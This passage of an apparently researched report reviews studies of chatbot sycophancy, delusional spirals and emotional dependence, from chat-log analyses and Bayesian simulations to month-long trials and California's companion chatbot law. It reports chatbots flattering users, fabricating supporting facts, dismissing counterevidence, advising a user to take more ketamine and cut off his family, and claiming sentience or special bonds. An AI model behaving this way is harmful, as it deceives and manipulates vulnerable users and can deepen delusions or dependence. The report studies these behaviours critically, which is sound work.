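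*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore et al., 2026) used the logs of 19 users from the same project to study how users and chatbots influenced each other. In its statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later delusional messages more likely, and this effect fades. The table gives the strength of the effect in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The half-life is the number of turns the influenced party takes before the effect halves.

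| Influence | Strength of one message | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's effect on its own later messages, which averaged 1.09, corresponding to nearly triple the odds of another delusional message. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to start a delusion and chatbots keep it going. This complicates the usual explanation that chatbots only echo their users, because such a chatbot would drop a delusion as soon as the user did.

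The model measures which messages predict others, which is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment. If a conversation stays on one topic, such as whether the universe is a simulation, the chatbot's messages could also look as if each had caused the next.

### How a story comes to fit too well

These logs contain extreme examples of narrative overfitting, but the same process can occur in a conversation about an ordinary quarrel. It has four steps:

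1. The user gives a one-sided account, usually in good faith, because they report what struck them as important.
2. The chatbot offers a story that explains the account.
3. The user looks for more facts with the story in mind. They remember those that fit, read ambiguous ones as fitting and explain away the rest, often with the chatbot's help.
4. The story now explains everything mentioned in the conversation, and both sides treat this coherence as evidence that it is true.

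In one of the 19 logs, the user presented counterevidence, including articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed it and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something others had "worked very hard to suppress". Other people would find it almost impossible to correct such a belief, because the user would expect them to deny it.

The choice of facts can greatly change how likely a belief seems. Suppose the woman from the start of this report, who suspects that a colleague is hostile, thinks the chance is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. She then lists five slights, each twice as likely if the colleague is hostile. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief, each slight doubles the odds, bringing them to 32 to 1, or 97%.

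This is correct only if the five slights are a fair sample of the colleague's behaviour, and she chose them because they fitted. Suppose the two meet 30 times in a month, and that a hostile colleague is cold in 40% of encounters and a friendly but busy one in 20%. The probability of at least five cold encounters is then 99.8% for the hostile colleague and 74% for the friendly one, so being able to list five is only about 1.3 times as likely if the colleague is hostile.

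| What the five slights represent | Justified belief that the colleague is hostile |
|---|---|
| A fair sample of five encounters | 97% |
| Five picked from 30 encounters, with nothing known about the others | 57% |
| Five picked from 60 encounters, with nothing known about the others | 50% |
| The only cold encounters out of 30 | 2% |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that encounters are independent, which real ones aren't. But the same five true facts can justify near certainty or almost no certainty, depending on what the woman left out. A chatbot that has heard only about the slights can't know which row applies unless it asks about the other encounters.

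### When the examples fit the guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths) describes a similar process mathematically. In its model, a person sees some evidence, picks a hypothesis and tells the chatbot what it is. The chatbot then supplies examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. The person applies Bayes' rule correctly, but wrongly assumes the examples are a fair sample of the world.

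Across many such people, the average belief in each hypothesis stays exactly where the initial evidence left it, because the chatbot has only returned their own guesses to them. But each person becomes increasingly certain of their guess, even without being biased or wanting it to be true. The model requires that they never suspect how the chatbot chose its examples.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with the number puzzle described earlier, in which the hidden rule was that all the numbers were even. The 557 participants saw the sequence 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They did this three times, with a new sequence from the chatbot each time.

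| Chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Standard GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The sequences people saw had a clearer effect on their confidence than on whether they found the rule. People who saw sequences that fitted their guess became more confident even when they were wrong, but they were not significantly less likely to find the rule than people who saw sequences that contradicted their guess. Contradicting people's guesses can evidently remove false confidence without helping them find the rule.

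Dropouts may have affected the results, since 16% of the group with random numbers gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group with fitting sequences. The puzzle also took about five minutes and was unrelated to participants' lives. People may hold a belief about their marriage more firmly, or have much better evidence about it.

### Whether a perfect reasoner could spiral

A person who reasons perfectly can still become convinced of something false, according to simulations by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50%. Each round of conversation works as follows:

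1. The user states an opinion, choosing each claim with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, and makes something up if necessary.
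4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim, even if the user later recovered. Each fact changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so reaching 99% takes 12 more facts for the false claim than for the true one.

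This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, because the chatbot kept confirming whichever opinion the user happened to voice first. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of its replies raised the rate significantly.

This user reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. The researchers then tested two remedies.

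One was to stop the chatbot from making things up. Spirals became rarer but were still more common the more sycophantic the chatbot was, because it could choose which of the two facts to report. Each fact has a 40% chance of supporting the false opinion, so if the user voices that opinion, the chance that at least one fact supports it is 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). A series of true facts can therefore support a false opinion, as in the example of the colleague.

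The other remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. This user has to estimate from the replies how slanted the advice is, whereas the users in Conlon and Schwardmann's discounting model have a fixed expectation. The warning made spirals much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50% of the replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the user noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. Combining the remedies still didn't eliminate spirals. A truthful but selective chatbot misled a warned user more than a chatbot that made things up did, probably because its selection was harder to detect.

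Chandra and colleagues regard the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That limit holds only within their model, where the user has no other source of information. A real person who reasons badly but talks to a sceptical friend may resist better.

### Milder cases

Most stories that fit too well probably never come close to a delusion. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) draws on the same collection of Reddit posts as the study of how users spot sycophancy. One problem it identifies is "digressing narratives", in which ChatGPT diverts the user's own understanding of a situation.

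One user had to dismiss a colleague and asked ChatGPT for help giving the email a firmer tone, because they tended to apologise too much. ChatGPT changed the account of what had happened to make the colleague a villain, and ended with something like a motivational speech about the user leading everyone into a new future.

Another user asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT replied that the user's feelings were completely justified and the colleague had been disrespectful, and it praised the user's bravery in raising the matter. The user later decided that they had read too much into the colleague's behaviour, and that following ChatGPT's advice would have escalated an imaginary conflict. Noshin and Sultana classify this case under "inducing delusion", a strong term for a misjudgment that the user corrected. Both stories come from people who noticed the problem, and those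 who didn't would have had no reason to post.

The colleague who becomes a villain also fits the theory of "affirmative narration" in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* The article describes recurring story templates, which it calls "masterplots", and how the chatbot comes across as an intelligent and reliable character.

Several of the 19 logs follow familiar story templates, such as the unrecognised genius or the truth that powerful people are hiding. These templates fill gaps in a story. If a colleague is cast as the villain, their silence in a meeting looks like scheming, although nobody has learned anything new about them. The article interprets selected dialogues, including some that preceded delusions or suicide, so it suggests how this can happen but not how often.

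### Why the story is hard to see from inside

Checking the facts in the story doesn't help, because the ones the user gave are accurate. Habits that work with people can also mislead users. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues point out in *Technological folie à deux* (2026) that listeners decide how much to believe a person partly by how confident they sound. Chatbots, however, write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right.

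A user's beliefs may change too gradually to notice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation, so a reviewer who read only one might find nothing wrong with it. But over many sessions the chatbot keeps validating the same account, and the user finds it harder to consider other explanations.

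Users may continue to spiral into delusion even after they suspect that their chatbot is telling them what they want to hear. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. A chatbot advised him to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family, and he did both. Allan Brooks believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues note that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

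People close to a user often notice more signs of harm than the user does. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm submitted to the Human Line Project, 95 by users themselves and 90 by relatives, partners, friends and others. Loss of insight, meaning that someone no longer recognises that they are unwell, appeared in about 60% of the reports by others and 22% of those by users. Social isolation appeared in about 84% of the reports by others and 31% of those by users.

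The two groups described different people, and relatives may have reported the more severe cases. The relatives' form also asked directly about isolation. But the gap in insight is what one would expect if the condition keeps people from recognizing that they have it, and isolation makes this worse by cutting them off from the people most likely to notice.

### Whether chatbots cause delusions

Some of these people might have become delusional anyway. Researchers interviewed by Columbia Magazine saw no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and suspected that the people in reported cases were already close to serious mental illness. Jared Moore, who led the study of the 19 logs, says in Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* that a chatbot's enthusiasm and warmth can destabilise "a user who is primed for delusion".

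Morrin and colleagues found previous mental illness in 32% of the reports and previous psychosis in 6%. The true figures are probably higher, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among people reporting on themselves, 55% had a psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8% had a psychotic disorder.

A user's illness may also cause the delusional chats, rather than result from them. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, talk for hours and have grand ideas, and would produce a long, delusional chat log with almost any chatbot. Mehta and colleagues describe this as the main alternative to their explanation. They note that people once included radio and television in their delusions, but this didn't mean the technology had caused them.

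A model of the chat logs predicted users' delusional messages significantly better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. This suggests that the chatbot's replies made a difference, but a worsening illness could still explain both the user's messages and the replies. The obvious experiment would be to try to induce delusions, which would be unethical.

Dohnány and colleagues simulated conversations instead. One copy of GPT-4o mini played users with varying degrees of paranoia about an incident at work, and another played the chatbot. In 300 conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows how a language model responds to paranoid text, but real users may respond differently.

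Press coverage is a further source of bias. Journalists choose cases with striking transcripts, and their stories lead more people to support groups. Many of the 19 logs and all 185 reports came through the same group, so the studies are not independent evidence. In the reports that gave a date, harm mostly began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update at the start of that period, but the group also began collecting these reports in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent cases best. Moore and colleagues cite one source that doesn't depend on the press or support groups, a review of psychiatrists' case notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

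These objections are strong against the claim that chatbots make healthy people psychotic, but weaker against the claim that they can prolong or worsen a developing delusion, because in the logs, chatbots supply new material and argue away doubts. Whichever claim is right, narrative overfitting can still occur in everyday conflicts, since the woman who suspects her colleague could reach 97% without being ill.

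### What makes spirals less likely

The risk depends heavily on the model. 404 Media describes a test in which researchers simulated a user who believed reality was a computer simulation. They compared chatbots' replies at the start of the conversation, after 50 turns and after all 116. According to PC Gamer, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were high-risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were much safer.

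*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested various models on 589 excerpts from the real chat logs of 18 users. Each model was given the conversation up to each user message and wrote the next reply. The original chatbots' replies contained delusional content, such as claims of sentience, 86% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4.

That comparison exaggerates the progress, because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they reran GPT-4o on the same excerpts, its rate was only 50%, even though it had written most of the original replies. The fairer comparison, from 50% to 16%, still shows a large improvement. But newer and larger models were not better in every respect. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment or claimed a special bond about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27% against 14%).

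Longer chat histories made some replies worse. With 350 earlier messages added, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. For GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional content by about four percentage points, even after accounting for how delusional the chatbot's earlier messages were.

Starting a new conversation might therefore help, though none of these studies tested whether it helps users. Users can also carry the old problem into the new conversation. One user in the logs had the chatbot write a message that would restore its personality, and pasted it into one new conversation after another. A person with a less extreme problem may retell the same one-sided story.

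In their study of the 19 logs, Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not claim to be sentient or express romantic or platonic attachment to users. Following this advice would remove two of the most common themes in the logs, but a chatbot could still help someone build a false theory of physics or a case against a colleague.

It is also unclear what the chatbot should write once a user is deluded. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, and their study didn't examine what happened when chatbots refused or corrected users. *DelusionEval* can't show how a user would respond to a new model's reply either, because the next message in the log is still the one the user wrote to the original chatbot.

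## Month-long trials of emotional dependence

Randomised trials can compare chatbots fairly, whereas the chat logs of people who came to harm can't show how they would have fared with a different one. Three large studies followed people for weeks, long enough for some dependence to develop. One, by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, varied how people talked to ChatGPT. The other two, which involved researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested a chatbot designed to befriend its users and the effects of taking a chatbot's advice.

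### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each person a way of talking to it and a type of topic:

- **Mode:** text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive.
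- **Topic:** anything the person liked, a daily personal prompt (such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for), or a daily non-personal prompt (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. Problematic use meant compulsive use that harmed the rest of the user's life.

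Most participants showed little emotional dependence. Their average score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers have no score from before that week, so they can't tell how much dependence developed in the first few days.

The table shows how the assigned modes and topics changed people's scores at the end of the four weeks, after adjusting for their earlier scores and how long they chatted each day.

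| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

All these differences are statistically significant but small. A warm human voice was associated with less dependence than text, although many people would expect it to create more. Fang and colleagues note that people disclosed more about themselves in text, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking, and that the text chatbot disclosed about as much in return.

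Once adjusted for time spent chatting, however, the comparison between voice and text is not purely randomised, because the mode also affected how long people chatted. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with the text version and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so six minutes a day was fairly heavy use of text but about average for voice. If people prone to dependence chat for longer, the adjustment compares unusually prone text users with ordinary voice users, which makes voice look better than it is.

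Across all the groups, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but participants also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so neither change is good evidence of ChatGPT's effects. The researchers note that holidays or the change of season could have caused both.

### Heavy users were lonelier and more dependent

The trial became best known for its findings about heavy use, but the researchers did not assign how much participants chatted. Participants chose how long to continue beyond the daily minimum, and some did not reach the minimum. Individual averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day.

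People who chatted longer were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less and scored higher for dependence and problematic use, after adjusting for their earlier scores. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with −0.05 for socialising and 0.03 for loneliness. The apparent advantages of voice disappeared among heavy users. Those who used the neutral voice for longer socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable text users.

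These correlations don't show that long chats made people lonely. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week might feel lonelier, see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more each evening. In the data he would look like someone harmed by heavy use. Adjusting for his loneliness in the first week wouldn't correct this, because he wasn't lonely then.

Chatbot use and loneliness may well increase each other. *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), an overview published by an app maker, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Participants who used social chatbots more became lonelier later, and lonelier participants later used chatbots more.

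Fang's group also found that people who had used companion chatbots such as Replika before the trial ended up more dependent, as did those who trusted ChatGPT more. The group treats these results as hypotheses for later studies. Trust, for instance, was measured only at the end, so dependence may have led to trust instead of the reverse.

### A chatbot that tries to make friends

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's behaviour causes dependence by varying that behaviour. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

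The researchers found a pattern in the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding this pattern made the model joke, express feelings, confide in the user and claim to have had personal experiences. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They created five versions by adding or subtracting different amounts, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 was the unmodified model. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and gave some versions a memory of earlier chats.

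The trial tested an idea from addiction research, which distinguishes "liking" an experience from "wanting" it. The two usually go together, but a person may keep going back to social media long after it has stopped being fun.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (below 0), averaged over the month. Participants answered on scales from 0 to 100.

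| Rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance, such as wanting to discuss problems with it or acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People's preference for the relationship-seeking versions shrank over the month. In the first conversation, they found these versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. They had come to like the relationship-seeking versions a little less and the relationship-avoiding ones more.

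Wanting, however, increased. Sadness at the end of conversations, the main measure of attachment, rose by about two points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones. People also felt less and less understood. In human friendships the initial excitement also fades, but people normally feel better understood as they get to know each other.

Liking, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at +0.5, and the strongest version, at +1, put people off. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model corresponded to about +0.28, not far below the level that created the most attachment.

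### How strong the evidence for "wanting" is

The researchers set the schedule for using the chatbot, so participants couldn't show how much they wanted it by using it more. The evidence of wanting is therefore mostly people's own reports that they felt sad or intended to seek AI companionship. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access. This might reflect growing attachment, or just the ordinary sadness of something ending.

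The researchers also tested behaviour by giving people the option to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. On average, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones.

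Kirk's team also looked at how much each person's liking and wanting of the chatbot changed. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. The researchers see this last pattern as a possible sign of dependence forming.

The 23% alone is not alarming, because a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance if the two trends were random, unrelated and each as likely to rise as to fall. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. About 4 more people in 100 (one in 23) showed the pattern when they talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. For people who also discussed personal matters instead of politics, the increase was about 9 in 100 (one in 11).

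### No lasting benefit to wellbeing

People felt slightly better (2.5 points out of 100) right after talking to a relationship-seeking version of the AI than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). The estimate for emotional health is precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

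People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A random person from the first group would be worse off than a random person from the second about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A single conversation had no such effect.

It is unclear whether the personal conversations did any harm. People who discussed their feelings for a month were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, but those who discussed politics for a month were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the daily talks about feelings may have taken the place of something more beneficial.

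Personal conversations also increased reliance by 8.6 points, whereas in the MIT and OpenAI trial they were associated with less emotional dependence. These results may not conflict, because the trials used different comparison groups. Kirk's measure of reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice, and the comparison group debated British politics, which gave them little advice to act on. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the comparison group could choose any topic, including their own problems.

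### Advice that people follow

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 British residents who had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, 59.5% said the same, since GPT-4o also offers suggestions about hobbies. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better measure than the 75.6% of how readily people act on personal advice.

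People didn't seem more cautious when more was at stake. An automated grader rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and people followed even the highest-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. They may have judged correctly that the advice was good, since the researchers had to filter out potentially harmful replies for only 22 of the 2,302 participants.

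People also care about the quality of advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if it was badly justified.

The advice didn't make people happier than a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than the control group, by 0.09 on the researchers' wellbeing scale. At the follow-up the difference had disappeared. Averages could hide serious harm to a few people, so the researchers also checked how many had developed markedly worse symptoms of anxiety or depression. About 6 to 8% had, with similar rates in all groups.

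People who followed the advice felt better than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Someone who is ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons. All the figures for following advice rely on people's own reports, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

One conversation can't create much dependence. The trial does show that people may act on a chatbot's advice and feel helped by it, but be no better off than if they had talked about gardening.

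### Why dependence is hard to recognise

Dependence may be hard to notice because it develops over time and each use can be sensible on its own. The trials support part of this explanation.

In Kirk's trial, mood improved right after a conversation, while any harm built up slowly. Sadness at parting grew by only about two points out of 100 each week. The gap in reliance between personal and political conversations grew by about one point a week, from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. People probably don't notice such small changes in themselves, but participants weren't asked whether they did.

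The idea that each use seems sensible is mostly conjecture, though it fits what people write about their experience. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analysed posts from r/ChatbotAddiction, a Reddit forum for people who struggle to stop using chatbots, and from a forum about the dangers of AI. One person had created an AI character for "deep conversations" and found it "comforting". In another post, a user asked, "Do AI chatbots actually help, or do they make things worse over time?" One user had exchanged "almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot".

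Teenagers who posted about Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, described a similar development. Their use seems to have started as harmless or even helpful and become about as hard to quit as an addiction, according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*. About a quarter of the posts suggested that the writer used the app for emotional support.

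People also can't see the human contact they would have had without a chatbot, such as a call to a friend after a bad day. There is some evidence that chatbots can make human contact less appealing. In another study from the paper on sycophancy and human interaction, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,400 Americans to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to have no chatbot conversations. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. According to the paper, sycophantic AI made interacting with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

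That result concerns how people felt about human contact, and doesn't establish that they failed to notice what they were missing. Participants in these trials also spent little time with the chatbots. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the average participant used ChatGPT for about two and a half hours in four weeks. If such light use displaces friends, it must do so by changing what people want rather than by taking up their time.

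A user's reaction to an outage or an update may therefore be the first clear sign of dependence. Zhu and colleagues summarise the case of a user who had relied on one AI companion for more than a year while isolated and under stress. A platform update made the companion colder and more distant. The user knew it wasn't human but felt rejected and manipulated, then grieved for a "virtual companion" and stopped using it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study that also found grief among some users after a companion's personality changed, and some GPT-4o users reacted similarly to its removal.

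The rise in sadness during the last week of Kirk's trial fits this idea. But nobody asked participants beforehand how much they expected to miss the chatbot, so it is a conjecture that the loss surprised them.

People seem to underestimate how much they use chatbots for companionship. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The gap depends on what counts as companionship-style behaviour, since a student who thanks a chatbot and mentions being tired may appear to be seeking companionship without being attached to the chatbot.

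*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 827 users of companion chatbots, many of whom acknowledged the risk of becoming dependent. The people who post on r/ChatbotAddiction have also noticed a problem, so their accounts can't show how many others have a problem they haven't noticed.

### Whether it is an addiction

Some users describe symptoms that closely resemble addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, studied Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted or worried that they were. They found three types: people absorbed in role-play, people attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and people who couldn't stop asking questions.

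*Are you addicted to your AI chatbot* (2026), the University of British Columbia's account of the study, says that the researchers compared 334 posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Some users couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, or saw their work and relationships suffer. One described chest pain when not chatting. Another wondered "why humanity refused me the kindness that a robot was offering me".

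There are also theoretical reasons to expect addiction to chatbots. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* notes that they are always available, respond quickly and personally, and carry little risk of rejection. People can become addicted to rewarding activities, such as gambling, without taking a drug.

However, a review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* concludes that the evidence does not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the reviewers accept that people form meaningful connections with chatbots, but say involvement varies widely.

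The dispute depends partly on the definition of attachment. *Human-AI attachment* explains that, in psychology, an attachment figure comforts a person in distress (a "safe haven") and gives them the confidence to explore (a "secure base"), and that the person seeks to be near this figure and suffers when separated. Kirk's trial measured sadness at parting, which alone doesn't meet this definition.

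Addiction involves more than wanting something, and in severe cases people continue despite serious harm to their health or livelihood. Kirk and colleagues found no such harm in the general population. They also note that a higher dose of a drug usually creates more dependence, whereas the most relationship-seeking chatbot put people off. They think it may be more accurate to say that chatbots displace healthier activities.

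Most users of companion apps don't behave like addicts either. In a survey described by the MIT Media Lab, 15% used their companion every day, 42% a few times a week, and more than 90% reported sessions of under an hour. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) compared the membership of Reddit forums from 2022 and 2023 and found no strong or consistent link between companion chatbots and addictive behaviour, but the companion forums did share many members with mental health forums.

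The research behind the claims of addiction is also weak. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, examined 22 empirical studies of chatbot engagement and dependence. Yan rated the evidence from 16 as lower in value and from the other six as moderate.

*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress after losing a chatbot may be an expected response and a consumer protection issue. Few people would call patients addicted to a clinic because they were upset when it closed without warning.

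The objections are good reasons not to treat chatbot addiction as an established diagnosis, but they don't show that the people in the Reddit studies are wrong about themselves. Zhu and colleagues point out that they can't tell from the posts whether AI caused someone's distress, worsened it or helped them cope. Someone who wants to stop, tries to and repeatedly fails meets this report's definition of dependence, whether or not a psychiatrist would diagnose an addiction.

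### Comfort for lonely people

Several studies suggest that chatbots reduce loneliness, at least for a while. Moen describes short experiments in which a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In a survey of Replika users cited by Chu and colleagues, 3% credited the chatbot with easing suicidal thoughts. If those users are right, they benefited far more than the average participant in any of these trials.

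The same people may experience both comfort and dependence. *Human 2.0*, a review, describes interviews with 21 Replika users and an analysis of Reddit posts about the app. Two of the four themes were that AI friends reduce loneliness and can become addictive. Similarly, in Anthropic's interviews, people who valued emotional support were also much more likely to fear dependence.

The longer-term evidence is less favourable, though much of it is correlational. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports on an August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which found that people who confided most in their AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. Yutong Zhang, who led the research, compared the companions to junk food. But unhappy people with no one else to confide in may also tell a chatbot more, so the correlation doesn't show that confiding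 made them unhappy.

Kirk's trial avoided this problem and found neither the harm nor the benefit. However, it recruited ordinary adults, many of whom were probably not very lonely. A short daily chat might do much more for an isolated widower than for someone with a family and a job, so we can't infer the effect on him from an average over the general population.

### Reminders to take a break

Some lawmakers have responded to the risk of dependence with timed reminders. California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 13 October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default show a notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The notice must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

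California's companion chatbot law gives adults less protection than minors. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, but they must send the three-hour reminders only to known minors, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025). Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

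California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, but its reporting duties don't begin until 1 July 2027, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. These reports concern crisis referrals, so they are unlikely to show whether break reminders work. New York had already passed a law on companion chatbots, S-3008C, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's as the first with protections tailored to minors.

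None of these trials tested a timed reminder, but the figures on use suggest that a reminder every three hours would reach few people. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 28 minutes a day, and over 90% of companion users in the survey above reported sessions of less than an hour. A teenager who chats for 20 minutes at a time, ten times a day, would never see the reminder. It would mainly reach people in very long sessions, who may need it most.

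People who do see the message may not learn much from it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study of warning labels, telling people that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference to how they rated it. Advice to take a break might still help someone who has lost track of time.

Reminding users of the value of human connection doesn't clearly reduce dependence either. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the text version of ChatGPT did this in about 23% of its messages, more often than the voice versions, yet its users were slightly more dependent. The trial didn't isolate the effect of these reminders, because the text version differed in many other ways. It may also have mentioned human connection more often because its users talked more about being lonely.

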